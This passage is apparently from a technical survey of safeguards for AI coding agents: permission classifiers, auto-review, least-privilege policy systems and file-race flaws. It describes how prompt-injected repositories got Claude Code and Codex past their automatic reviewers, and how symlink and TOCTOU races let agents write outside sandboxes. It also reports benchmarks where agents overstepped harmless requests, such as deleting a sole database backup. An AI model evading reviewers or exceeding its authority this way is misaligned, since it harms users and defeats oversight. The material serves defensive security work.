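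Prompts also lead people to remove protection altogether. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users had used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. People reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they pay more attention to larger decisions.

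Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weak because users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer who switches back to manual approval for work on production infrastructure. If others do the same, serious harm will be more common in manual sessions even if manual review is as good as auto mode.

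### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, a second model that decides whether an action may run. On August 14, 2026, it became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans. The documentation now describes it as the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. A Claude Code session handles an action in this order:

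1. The user's deny rules and explicit ask rules apply before anything else.
2. Tools that can't change anything run without review, as do commands that a narrow allow rule covers. Auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
3. File edits inside the project run without review, although Claude Code has separate rules for some protected paths.
4. The classifier reviews other actions, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. A fast first stage answers only yes or no. If it objects, a second stage reasons about the same material and makes the final decision.

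The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or anything else the agent wrote. Anthropic removes this material so that neither planted instructions nor the agent's justifications can influence the decision. As a result, the classifier can't check where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. A separate filter scans tool results for planted instructions before the agent reads them and adds a warning if it finds any.

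When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or stops if nobody is there to ask. If Anthropic's server is reviewing the actions and returns no verdict on one, Claude Code blocks that action. A project's settings can't turn auto mode on, so a cloned repository can't remove the prompts that way.

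Anthropic published these error rates for an early version, whose classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Test | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Harmful actions missed, among 52 real cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Harmful actions missed, among 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

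Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", but it comes from only 52 cases, so an ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the branch's history.

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic cases, and the miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7% after the changes. Some of the cases were new to Anthropic, so the improvement probably isn't limited to known attacks. The default classifier now runs on Claude Sonnet 5.

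BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an independent stress test with much worse results. Its 128 scenarios varied factors such as how many objects an action would affect and how risky the environment was. Auto mode failed to block 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (19.8%). Earlier steps allowed 93 of the 253 actions before they reached the classifier, but the miss rate was still 70.3% among the actions that did reach it. The scenarios concentrated on borderline cases, so these rates don't apply to routine work, but they show how much a published miss rate depends on which cases the tester chooses.

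### Codex's Auto-review

When Codex needs to leave its sandbox, for example to contact a blocked network address or write outside the workspace, auto-review handles the request that would otherwise go to the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer method after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

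The reviewer is another Codex agent, which ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking when OpenAI published these results. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it receives tool results. These give it more evidence about what a command will do, but may also contain text written by an attacker. Codex ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. In synthetic cases, it refused 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent went too far, and 99.3% of prompt-injected actions that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The injection figure falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though OpenAI says that most of the extra misses were not serious. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and they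 don't expect systems of this kind to provide firm guarantees. OpenAI says that, within the company, Codex must also run in its sandbox and under a network policy that blocks unwanted destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, an outside firm commissioned by Anthropic, compared the two products on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each.

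| Product | Attacks that succeeded with automatic review | Attacks that succeeded with permission checks off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with Anthropic's latest models | 0% | 0.09% |
| Codex, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

Anthropic presents the zero result as evidence for auto mode, but its models resisted nearly every attack without auto mode, so the test left it almost nothing to prevent. The Codex results are more informative about automatic review, because switching it on cut successful attacks by about two thirds. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review soon afterwards, which could change its figures.

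### What the error rates mean over a year

Suppose an agent issues 200 commands a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. Over 250 working days, it issues 50,000 commands, of which 50 are harmful and 49,950 are harmless. The number of harmful commands missed is 50 times the miss rate, and the number of needless interruptions is 49,950 times the false-alarm rate.

| Reviewer | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Missed harms a year | Needless interruptions a year |
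|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person who sees a prompt for every command | 86.4% | 100%, since every prompt interrupts | 43 | 49,950, or 200 a day |
| Auto mode, fast stage alone | 6.6% | 8.5% | 3 | 4,246, or 17 a day |
| Auto mode, both stages | 17% | 0.4% | 8 or 9 | 200, or about 4 a week |
| Auto mode, at the stress test's rates | 81.0% | 19.8% | 40 or 41 | 9,890, or 40 a day |
| Auto-review, if it saw every command | 9.7% | 0.9% | 5 | 450, or about 9 a week |

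The rates come from different tests, so the table can't show which product is safer. It does show the effect of Anthropic's second stage, which prevents about 4,000 needless blocks a year but lets through roughly five more harmful commands. Harmful commands are so rare that even with both stages, only about one block in six stops real harm. A user who notices this may start to dismiss the blocks as she did the prompts.

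The interruption counts for the automatic reviewers are upper limits, because the agent often finds another method without asking the user. Codex also sends only about 7% of actions to its reviewer, which would reduce its needless refusals to around 32 a year. But the reviewer would then miss any harmful command that stayed inside the sandbox.

Eight or nine missed harms a year may be tolerable if each can only damage a disposable copy of the project, but not if any of them could delete a production database. The calculation holds only if harmful commands are a random mix of the kinds in the tests. An attacker can try many versions of a hostile repository against a copy of the same product and publish only one that works. The miss rate for that repository may be close to 100%.

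### The AI Now Institute's demonstration

On July 8, 2026, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, published a demonstration of such a repository. They asked Claude Code and Codex to check a third-party codebase for security problems, with each product's automatic review switched on. Text in the repository described a hostile program as a routine part of the work, and both products ran it on the user's machine without asking.

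Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that the attack worked on standard installations, without plug-ins or special settings. It affected Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and Codex with GPT-5.5. The researchers informed Anthropic and OpenAI and offered to help verify the findings, although they noted that the work fell outside both companies' disclosure policies. The article mentions no reply from either company.

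Hiding tool results from the classifier, as Anthropic does, doesn't prevent this kind of error. The planted text misleads the main agent, which then requests an action that looks reasonable for the user's task. A reviewer would have to know what the program does to recognise the danger, and can't learn that from the command or the user's request.

The AI Now Institute concludes that organisations should not use AI agents for cyber defence or critical infrastructure. It also advises against any agent that reads untrusted data and can run arbitrary code. It considers human approval insufficient because people under time pressure stop reviewing prompts properly. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI told Infosecurity Magazine that the researchers' conclusion about defensive work goes too far. He blames designs in which one process handles untrusted data, can run commands and has access to a sensitive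 system, with only a classifier as protection.

Mahammadli's narrower conclusion fits the evidence better. One successful demonstration shows that automatic review can fail on a hostile repository, but not how often it does. It also didn't test an agent confined to a microVM with no credentials and no open network, where a mistaken approval would do little damage. But the institute's warning applies to a developer who runs an agent on her own laptop, where it can access her keys, and relies on the reviewer to recognise hostile code.

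## Permissions limited to the task

A mistaken approval does less damage if the agent has few permissions. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the principle of least privilege, which holds that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. Coding agents usually have many more. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), GitHub's official MCP server offers over 90 tools, and most harnesses give users no easy way to select a safe subset. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, notes that an attacker who controls the agent gains the combined permissions of every tool it has loaded. Servers also request more permissions as they gain features, but don't give any up when features are removed.

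Excess permissions expose an agent to confused deputy attacks, in which an attacker tricks a program into doing something that the program is allowed to do but the attacker isn't. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a phone app that isn't allowed to read the phone's location but gets it through the settings app, which is. In the running example, a stranger who files a bug report can't push code to the developer's repository, but the agent can. If the agent follows an instruction planted in the report, the hosting site will treat the push as a valid request from the developer's account.

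Conventional applications tie a permission to a logged-in user or a transaction. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that this is harder with an agent because planning steps, retrieved documents, tool results and model-written arguments can all come between the user's request and the action. A permission based only on the developer's account therefore can't distinguish her task from the stranger's.

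### A small policy for the failing test

A policy for the running example might have four rows. The harness refuses anything that no row covers, such as reading the SSH key.

| Subject | Operation | Resource | Condition | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent in this session | Read | Files in the workspace | None | End of session |
| The agent in this session | Write | The source file under test | None | When the failing test passes |
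| The agent in this session | Run | The project's test command | Inside a sandbox with no network | End of session |
| The agent in this session | Push | One branch of the developer's repository | The full test suite has passed since the last edit | After one push |

Suppose the agent makes three tool calls:

1. It asks to edit the source file while the test still fails. The second row covers this, so the harness makes the edit.
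2. The test now passes, and the agent asks to push the repair. The fourth row names the right branch, but the full suite hasn't run since the edit, so the harness refuses.
3. The full suite reveals another failure, and the agent asks to edit the source file again. Its permission to write expired when the original test passed, so the harness refuses.

The last refusal blocks useful work, so a policy with short-lived permissions needs a way to renew them. Renewal can't depend only on the model's output.

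The policy also doesn't control what the test code does once it starts, which is why the third row requires a sandbox.

*Before the Tool Call* (2026) defines such a check as a function of the tool call, the policy, and a "passport" recording the agent's identity and limits. It returns a decision to allow, deny or escalate, along with a signed log entry. The same inputs must always give the same decision, which rules out a language model as the judge. The function denies the call if the passport has expired or the policy is missing. Rashidi reports that a strict policy of this kind cut attack success from 74.6% to 0% in the system's own evaluation, which assumes that nobody has compromised the enforcement software. A policy that refused every call would also score 0%, so this result alone doesn't show whether the strict policy still allows legitimate calls.

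### PORTICO: permissions that close with the subtask

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) addresses permissions that remain in force after the subtask that justified them has ended. Its system, PORTICO, grants revocable capabilities, each for one operation on one resource. In the paper's main example, the agent must add a timeout setting to one file and propagate it to a second.

1. PORTICO compiles a task contract, which lists the files available at the start, the extra permissions the agent may request, the events that end those permissions, and actions that are always forbidden. At first, the agent can use only the first file, its test and the test command.
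2. The agent requests access to the second file. The contract provides for this, so PORTICO issues handles, which are references that work only for that file, that operation and that grant. The request itself doesn't read or change anything.
3. In the next round, the agent reads and edits the second file through the handles.
4. PORTICO runs the tests itself. When they pass, it revokes the grant and removes the handles from the agent's list of tools. A statement by the model that it has finished has no effect.
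5. If the agent tries an old handle, PORTICO rejects it before anything happens. A new grant requires a new trusted event, such as a person's approval or the start of another phase of work.

An unrelated notes file stays out of reach throughout because no rule in the contract covers it.

Santos-Grueiro tested PORTICO with Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open model, on 17 scenarios containing tempting but forbidden files, 37 tasks that included work needing extra permissions, and 14 legitimate tasks surrounded by hostile or misleading material. He ran each five times.

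| Measure | Full access | Fixed allowlist | Coarse sandbox | PORTICO without grants | PORTICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden effects, tempting files | 100% | 82% | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Success, work needing extra permissions | 97% | 97% | 97% | 21% | 87% |
| Forbidden effects, misleading material | 31% | 30% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Success, misleading material | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% |

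The success rates are the most useful part of this table. Fixing a narrow set of permissions at the start made most of the harder tasks impossible, and granting more on request recovered all but about ten percentage points of the loss. The zeros show only that PORTICO enforced its contract, because the same contract defined what the scorer counted as a violation.

To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a copy that issued the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. The copy allowed all ten attempts to reread a file after the subtask had ended, and PORTICO allowed none. The result was the same in six further cases involving late file writes, Git changes and network requests. A separate list that the monitor never read determined which of those effects were forbidden. The comparison confirms that revocation works but does not measure how often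 a real agent misuses an old permission.

PORTICO showed no safety benefit on 14 tasks from eight real Python projects, including Flask and Requests, because even the agent with full access finished every task without a forbidden effect. In supplementary runs, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of task and model, while the version without revocation succeeded in all 42. PORTICO failed when a contract closed a permission too early or offered no trusted way to reopen it, or when the model didn't request the permission again. The third tool call in the small policy above fails for the same reason.

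### FORGE: rules about how an action came about

Whether an action is safe can depend on what the agent read beforehand. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a system whose policies can allow or block an action on that basis. The policies are written in Datalog, a database query language based on if-then rules. Datalog suits this job because evaluation always finishes and gives one definite answer.

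1. FORGE intercepts the harness's calls and records each message, tool call and result as an event. It links each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it.
2. When the agent attempts an action, FORGE collects facts about the action, the verified identity behind it, and every event that may have led to it.
3. The Datalog engine applies the rules. A rule that denies the action overrides one that allows it, and the operator sets a default for actions that no rule covers.
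4. FORGE lets the action run, or blocks it and tells the agent why, so that the agent can correct the problem and try again.

A policy against leaks might contain these rules, where ":-" means "if":

```
Untrusted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Untrusted(y).
Secret(x)    :- DependsOn(x, y), Secret(y).
Deny(a)      :- SendsOutside(a), Untrusted(a), Secret(a).
```

The first two rules pass labels along a chain of events of any length. If the agent reads a stranger's bug report and then a private file, everything it produces afterwards carries the labels of both. The third rule then stops it from sending anything outside, though it would have allowed a message that depended on only one of them.

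FORGE is a reference monitor, a concept that Palumbo and colleagues trace to a 1972 study by James Anderson for the US Air Force. Its guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts are accurate. A hostile test suite could break the first condition by opening a raw network connection that bypasses the libraries FORGE monitors, so FORGE also needs a sandbox beneath it.

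Palumbo and colleagues applied FORGE to VS Code's Copilot Chat, a coding agent. Their policy blocked every push until three scanners had checked the relevant edits for leaked secrets, unsafe dependencies and insecure code. A scan counted only if it ran after the edit. In their demonstration, the agent wrote a search feature that passed the unit tests but was vulnerable to database injection, then tried to push it. FORGE blocked the push, the agent ran the missing scan, the scanner found the flaw, and the agent fixed it. Such a policy can help control harmful edits that a sandbox allows, such as a weakened password check, but only if the scanner detects the problem.

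A larger test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which tool results can contain planted instructions. A GPT-4o agent attempted 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacked ones, five times each. All four configurations below also repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results, a simple defence built into the benchmark.

| Added defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
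|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A model chooses the permitted tools from the user's request | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE with a strict information-flow policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE with a policy on the origin of each action | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The strict policy forbids consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted text. Since each model reply may depend on the whole conversation, one untrusted document affects everything that follows. For a coding agent in a stranger's repository, the first file it opens would be such a document. The last policy in the table is more practical because its decisions depend on whether the user requested the particular effect and where the target came from, but it still reduced the share of harmless work completed by 21 percentage points.

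The model-chosen tool list cost about half as much and stopped most of the attacks. It would probably help a coding agent less, because the agent nearly always needs a shell tool, which can do almost anything.

Blocking some actions can help an agent complete more tasks. On a customer-service benchmark, FORGE raised the success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on shop tasks. The gains came mainly from tasks in which FORGE had blocked an action, so its explanations of why a step was wrong appear to have helped the agent finish correctly. Each decision typically took under a millisecond.

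### SEAgent and AgentBound: agents and tool servers

The confused deputy problem gets worse when several agents work together, because an agent that lacks a permission can get another agent to use it on its behalf. Ji and colleagues designed SEAgent for this situation. It uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy sets limits that the programs it governs can't relax.

1. An operator gives each agent, tool and database labels that describe its security properties.
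2. During the session, SEAgent records how information flows between them, including across agents and over several rounds of conversation.
3. When an agent calls a tool, SEAgent compares the path that led to the call with its policies, then blocks the call, allows it or asks the user.

Suppose a third-party research agent asks the coding agent to push a commit. The coding agent has permission to push, but SEAgent can refuse because the request started with an agent that lacks that permission.

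Ji and colleagues report that no attack succeeded against SEAgent in tests that included AgentDojo and a second injection benchmark, whether the attack came through a tool result, a poisoned database, an untrusted agent or a confused deputy. SEAgent completed about as many ordinary tasks as an agent with no protection. IsolateGPT, an earlier design that isolates each tool and relies on a language model to plan the work, lost up to 34% of task success and wrongly flagged up to 20% of cases when tasks needed several tools.

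These are the best combined figures of any design here, but they depend on generous assumptions. Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action outside the minimum set that the user's request requires. They concede that this set is usually unknown in advance, so they assume that agents overstep only when an attacker prompts them. They also assume that the tools are trustworthy, which excludes a malicious MCP server.

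*AgentBound* (2025) deals with those servers by borrowing from the permission system on Android phones.

1. The server comes with a manifest, a file that declares the kinds of resource it may use, such as files, network addresses, environment variables or the clipboard.
2. The user sees a consent dialog and fills in the specifics. For example, she might let a file server read the project and write only its README file, and let a web server contact one documentation site.
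3. If the agent later tries to add a permission that the manifest doesn't declare, the enforcement engine stops the execution.

This would have limited the local servers that Claude Code runs outside its shell sandbox with the user's full access. It is also less tiring than approving every call, since the user chooses the permissions when setting up the server. But the server keeps the same permissions for every task, so one that may write the README can do so even during a task unrelated to documentation.

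### Who writes the policy

All four designs enforce whatever policy they receive, including any mistakes in it. Rashidi found that every mechanism in his survey assumes an honest policy author and that none deals with errors in writing policies. The assumption of honesty is especially doubtful for AgentBound if the developer of a malicious server supplies the manifest. The user's consent is then the main safeguard, and Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests that it may offer little protection.

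Even honest authors can make mistakes when writing contracts. Santos-Grueiro deliberately altered the contract for the timeout task to include such mistakes. The agent couldn't finish when he removed the optional permission. He also added a permission for the wrong file, and PORTICO let the agent read it, as the faulty contract allowed. These tests show what authoring errors can cause, but he didn't measure how long contracts take to write or whether two authors would write the same one.

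Defenders of these systems can reply that a written policy is at least open to inspection. Palumbo and colleagues point out that software can check Datalog rules for contradictions and redundancies before they are used, which nobody can do with a model's judgement. Policy writers can also reuse their work. Eight templates covered the 70 contracts that Santos-Grueiro examined and reproduced the structure of 35 of 36 held-out cases. Those cases all came from his own collection, so the templates may work less well on other people's projects.

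A language model could write the policy instead. Palumbo and colleagues allow one to translate written instructions into Datalog, but warn that it may omit or invent conditions. They recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule is based on a requirement. An earlier system, Conseca, has a model write a new policy for each task, which avoids manual work but gives no assurance that the policy matches what the user wants. According to Rashidi, AgentBound derives permissions from a server's source code. The code shows which permissions the program uses, which may be more than the user wants to grant.

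The tool list in the AgentDojo test offers some direct evidence on policies that a model infers. It reduced the attack success rate from 14.1% to 3.1%, but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell by ten percentage points. The model chose the list from the user's request, so text planted in a tool result couldn't influence the choice. It would also be sensible for coding agents to propose permissions and show them to the developer before opening the repository.

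Few developers will write a contract for every failing test. Project-wide rules, such as a scan before each push, are more realistic because a team writes them once and keeps using them.

### Permitted but unwanted

A correct policy can still permit an action the user never wanted. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents do more than a harmless request calls for, with no attacker present. Its benchmark, OverEager-Bench, contains 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, covering Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands with six models. The researchers switched off permission checks to see what the agents would do without them.

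In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a directory containing two junk files, two project files and an old backup that holds the only copy of the login details for a production database. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but three of the four products deleted the backup.

Qu and colleagues wrote each scenario in two versions, identical except that one prompt stated what the user had authorised. Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of paired scenarios with that statement and 17.1% without it. The significance test they report implies 13 oversteps among about 76 pairs, which is enough to establish the direction of the effect but not the exact rate. Removing the statement raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points on every model they compared this way.

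The benchmark admits a scenario only if a scripted reckless agent falls into more of its traps than a cautious one, so these rates don't describe everyday work. The differences between products are more informative. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model, while OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model in every harness, the rate still ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%.

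Stating the scope in the prompt is therefore worth the few seconds it takes, but this only influences the model. Enforcing the scope requires a permission system. The four designs would handle the deletion of the backup differently. PORTICO would refuse it if the contract covered only the two junk files, and allow it if the contract covered the whole directory. A FORGE rule could limit deletion to files that the user had mentioned. AgentBound would allow the deletion if the server had write access to the directory. A SEAgent policy based on untrusted influence would allow it because there was none, but a policy that required confirmation for every deletion would catch it.

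Rashidi found no access-control paper in his survey that addresses overeager actions. PORTICO comes closest, since its tests include plausible files that the task doesn't need. But its contract requires someone to know the right scope beforehand. In a tidy-up, that person would have to sort the junk from the valuable files, which is most of the task. For requests like this, a broad permission with staged changes, as in YoloFS, is more practical because the developer would see the backup on the list of deletions before losing it.

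## Races between checking a file and using it

Permission rules usually identify a file by its path. A harness that allows edits only in the workspace checks the path in a tool call against its rules and then opens the file. If another process changes which file the path points to between those two steps, the harness opens a file it never checked. This is a time-of-check-to-time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw.

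Two research projects on secure operating systems described flaws of this kind in the 1970s. Bishop and Dilger analysed how such flaws arise with files in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (1996), and their account still fits the flaws researchers find in coding agents.

### Why a path is not a stable reference

Their main example is a Unix program that runs with administrator rights on behalf of an ordinary user and saves data to a file she names. The program first checks with the kernel whether the user herself may write to that file. If so, it opens the file using its own, greater rights.

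| Step | Privileged program | Another process | What the path names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that the user may write to the path | | The user's own file |
| 2 | | Replaces the file with a link | The system's password file |
| 3 | Opens the path and writes | | The system's password file |

The interval between steps 1 and 3 is the race window. Several versions of the terminal program xterm had this flaw in the feature that logs a session to a file.

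The check returns the correct result, but that result may be out of date by step 3, when the program relies on it. The kernel finds a file by looking up each part of its path in turn, and it repeats the search every time a program uses the path. Bishop and Dilger compare a path to a chain of pointers, any of which someone might redirect. A file descriptor points directly to the open file, and no other process can redirect it. If two calls both use the path, it can therefore be redirected to a different file between them. A program can avoid this by opening the file in the first call and using the resulting descriptor in the second.

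An attack needs such a gap and also an untrusted user who can change what the path names while the gap is open. Let w(I, x) be true if an untrusted user can change x during the interval I. For a file f inside the directories d₁ to dₙ, Bishop and Dilger show that

w(I, d₁/d₂/…/dₙ/f) = w(I, d₁) ∨ w(I, d₂) ∨ … ∨ w(I, dₙ) ∨ w(I, f)

where ∨ means "or". One unprotected directory anywhere in the path is enough. A scanner can look for gaps in source code, but whether an attacker can use them depends on the permissions of a particular machine. Their prototype flagged 24 possible gaps in one version of the mail program sendmail, which a person then had to check.

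### The same gap in a harness

With a coding agent, an attacker can usually change the path, because the agent's commands need write access to the workspace. Suppose the agent in the running example asks to edit the source file. The harness checks that the path lies in the workspace, then opens the file. Between these two steps, a process left behind by the hostile test suite could replace the file's parent directory with a link to a directory outside the workspace. The harness would then edit a file in that directory instead.

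The sandbox around the test suite doesn't prevent this if the harness runs outside it with the developer's full permissions. The harness then corresponds to the privileged program, and the sandboxed test to the untrusted user.

Jha's *Breaking the Workspace Boundary* describes a race of this kind in Claude Code on macOS. A malicious repository could stay inside the Bash sandbox and still get the Edit tool, which runs outside it, to overwrite a file that the sandbox explicitly protected. The user saw no approval request, and the logs recorded no denial. According to Jha, Anthropic rated the flaw high severity (7.7 out of 10). This account comes from the flaw's discoverers at the security firm CodeAnt.

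The window between check and use in a file tool is usually very short. It can last for seconds when a model has to reason between the two, as *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found with browser agents.

### True races and incomplete checks

Many flaws that look like races are errors in the check itself, since the attack works even if nothing changes after the check. An attacker can put a symbolic link in place beforehand, and because Git can store these links, a repository can come with one. Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes malicious repositories that used links to get six coding assistants, including Cursor, Claude Code and Amazon Q Developer, to access files outside the workspace.

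CVE-2026-39861, a flaw in Claude Code, could also be exploited without a race. According to OSV's *GHSA-vp62-r36r-9xqp* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, a sandboxed command could create a link that pointed outside the workspace. When Claude Code later wrote to a path through that link, its unsandboxed process followed the link without asking the user. Writing outside the workspace required both the sandboxed command and the unsandboxed process. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.64. NVD's *CVE-2026-39861* classifies it as path traversal and link following.

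Claude Code's deny rules had a related weakness. The agent could read a file through a link even if the user had denied access to that file. OSV's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025) records a fix in version 1.0.120, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-25724* records a fix for much the same problem in version 2.1.7.

The reference file server for MCP had two flaws in 2025. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) describes a check that compared the beginnings of paths as text, so a forbidden directory could pass if its name began with the name of a permitted one. The other flaw, described in OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), let links inside permitted directories lead to files outside them. The server tried to resolve links, but Wiz's *CVE-2025-53109* traces the flaw to faulty error handling during that step. Another MCP file server, fast-filesystem-mcp, never resolved links, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-67364* (2026).

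A server can also make the right check in too few places. *iceener/files-stdio-mcp-server* (Eve, 2026) reports that the server of that name refused to read a file through a link leading outside the permitted directory, but its search tool returned the file's contents. The search checked only the directory where it started, not each entry it reached. Eve, an automated security researcher, confirmed this on a running copy, and the maintainer had not replied when the report appeared in September 2026. The reference server, which has about 2.8 million downloads a month, now checks every entry.

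OpenClaw has had several true races. Its "file bridge" handles file requests for the sandbox, and one version checked a path and then read the file in a separate step. The maintainers rated this flaw, CVE-2026-41296, critical and fixed it in version 2026.3.31. OSV's *GHSA-9p3r-hh9g-5cmg* (2026) lists it under the standard class for TOCTOU flaws. A month earlier, GitLab's *GHSA-7xmq-g46g-f8pv* (2026) had described the same mistake in OpenClaw's handling of media files. A similar race in sandbox writes lasted until version 2026.4.22, according to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-44112*.

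| Flaw class | Needs a race? | Where it occurred | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check compares paths as text | No | MCP reference server | Compare whole directory names |
| The check ignores links or mishandles them | No | MCP reference server, fast-filesystem-mcp, Claude Code's deny rules | Resolve links before deciding, and refuse if that fails |
| The check covers only the starting directory | No | files-stdio-mcp-server | Check every entry |
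| The path changes after a correct check | Yes | Claude Code on macOS, OpenClaw | Tie the check to the file that the program uses |

The first three remedies don't prevent races. Even if a harness resolves every link correctly, another process can change what the resulting path points to before the harness uses it. Miggo's *CVE-2025-53110* reports that the reference server's write functions also had a gap between check and write, though this is based on one security vendor's reading of the code.

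### Four ways to close the gap

A program can avoid this race by opening the file first, checking what the descriptor points to, and then reading or writing only through that descriptor. This works if the program checks the object it opened. *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU* (Naeem and Henry, 2026) describes a repair in the container runtime crun that used descriptors but opened the files by name and did not check what it had opened. A later change added the check.

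The program also has to use descriptors everywhere. OpenClaw had defences based on descriptors, but its developers found that some sandbox operations bypassed them, according to OSV's *GHSA-rm5c-4rmf-vvhw* (2026). A 2022 repair to the Linux package manager rpm left a similar gap. It used descriptors in most cases, but rpm still set a file's permissions by name when an upgrade left the file's contents unchanged.

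A descriptor determines which file the program uses, but not what the file contains, so another process may still change the contents between the check and the read. Creating, deleting or renaming a file also requires a name, but the program can hold a descriptor for the parent directory and give only the file's name within it, which leaves an attacker much less of the path to change.

On Linux, the kernel can restrict where a path leads while resolving it. A program calls `openat2` with a starting directory and a flag that forbids the path from leading outside it, and the call fails if a link would do so. The harness then doesn't need to resolve the path itself and risk the path changing before the file is opened.

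This protects only the opening of files, and the call doesn't exist on macOS, where Jha's team found its race. The call also doesn't detect a hard link, which is a second name for the same file, because following one involves no redirection.

Mounting, which attaches a file system or directory at a chosen place, is harder to make safe. The traditional Linux `mount` call takes its source and target as paths and has no such flags. Even if a container runtime checks a path before passing it to `mount`, the kernel looks the path up again. A library that returns a checked path as text has the same weakness, because what the path points to can change before the caller uses it. Newer Linux mount calls can take descriptors instead of paths, but runtimes have to adopt those calls.

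An atomic operation closes the gap by doing the check and the action in one step. For example, a program can have the kernel create a file only if nothing already has that name. This would have helped with a flaw in Claude Code's copy command, which wrote the agent's replies to a predictable path in a shared temporary directory. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-46406* (2026), another user of the same computer could place a link there in advance or read the replies. An atomic create does not follow such a link, but keeping the replies private also requires strict file permissions. OSV's *CVE-2026-46406* (2026) records a fix in version 2.1.128.

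The kernel offers such operations only for certain combinations. For example, no system call writes to a file only if the developer has approved the edit. An atomic step can also act on the wrong location. OpenClaw's write function prepared a file and then moved it into position, a common way to avoid exposing a half-written file, but it gave the destination as an ordinary path. OSV's *GHSA-xvx8-77m6-gwg6* explains that code in the sandbox could change a parent directory at the right moment and redirect the finished file.

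The advisory also notes that the redirected file stayed within the container's view of the disk, so the sandbox limited the damage even though the harness's check had failed. This supports the fourth remedy, which is to run the file tools inside the sandbox too. The kernel then applies the sandbox's rules to whatever file the path points to at the moment of use. An attacker who wins the race can redirect the edit only to a file that the sandbox already allows the agent to change. The harness's check still catches mistakes and produces useful prompts, but security no longer depends on it.

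For a coding agent, the best first step is to run the file tools inside the sandbox. Both the link flaw in Claude Code and the race that Jha reports depended on a file tool that ran outside it. OpenClaw has had at least seven advisories for file races, in releases up to April 2026, which suggests that it is hard to fix every file operation individually.

Even so, a sandbox doesn't protect files inside the workspace that only the harness guards, such as a hook file it checks by path. Setting up the sandbox can also involve races, as in the runc flaws of 2025. Any program that handles files from outside the boundary still needs file descriptors or restricted lookups.

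### Why a failed attack proves little

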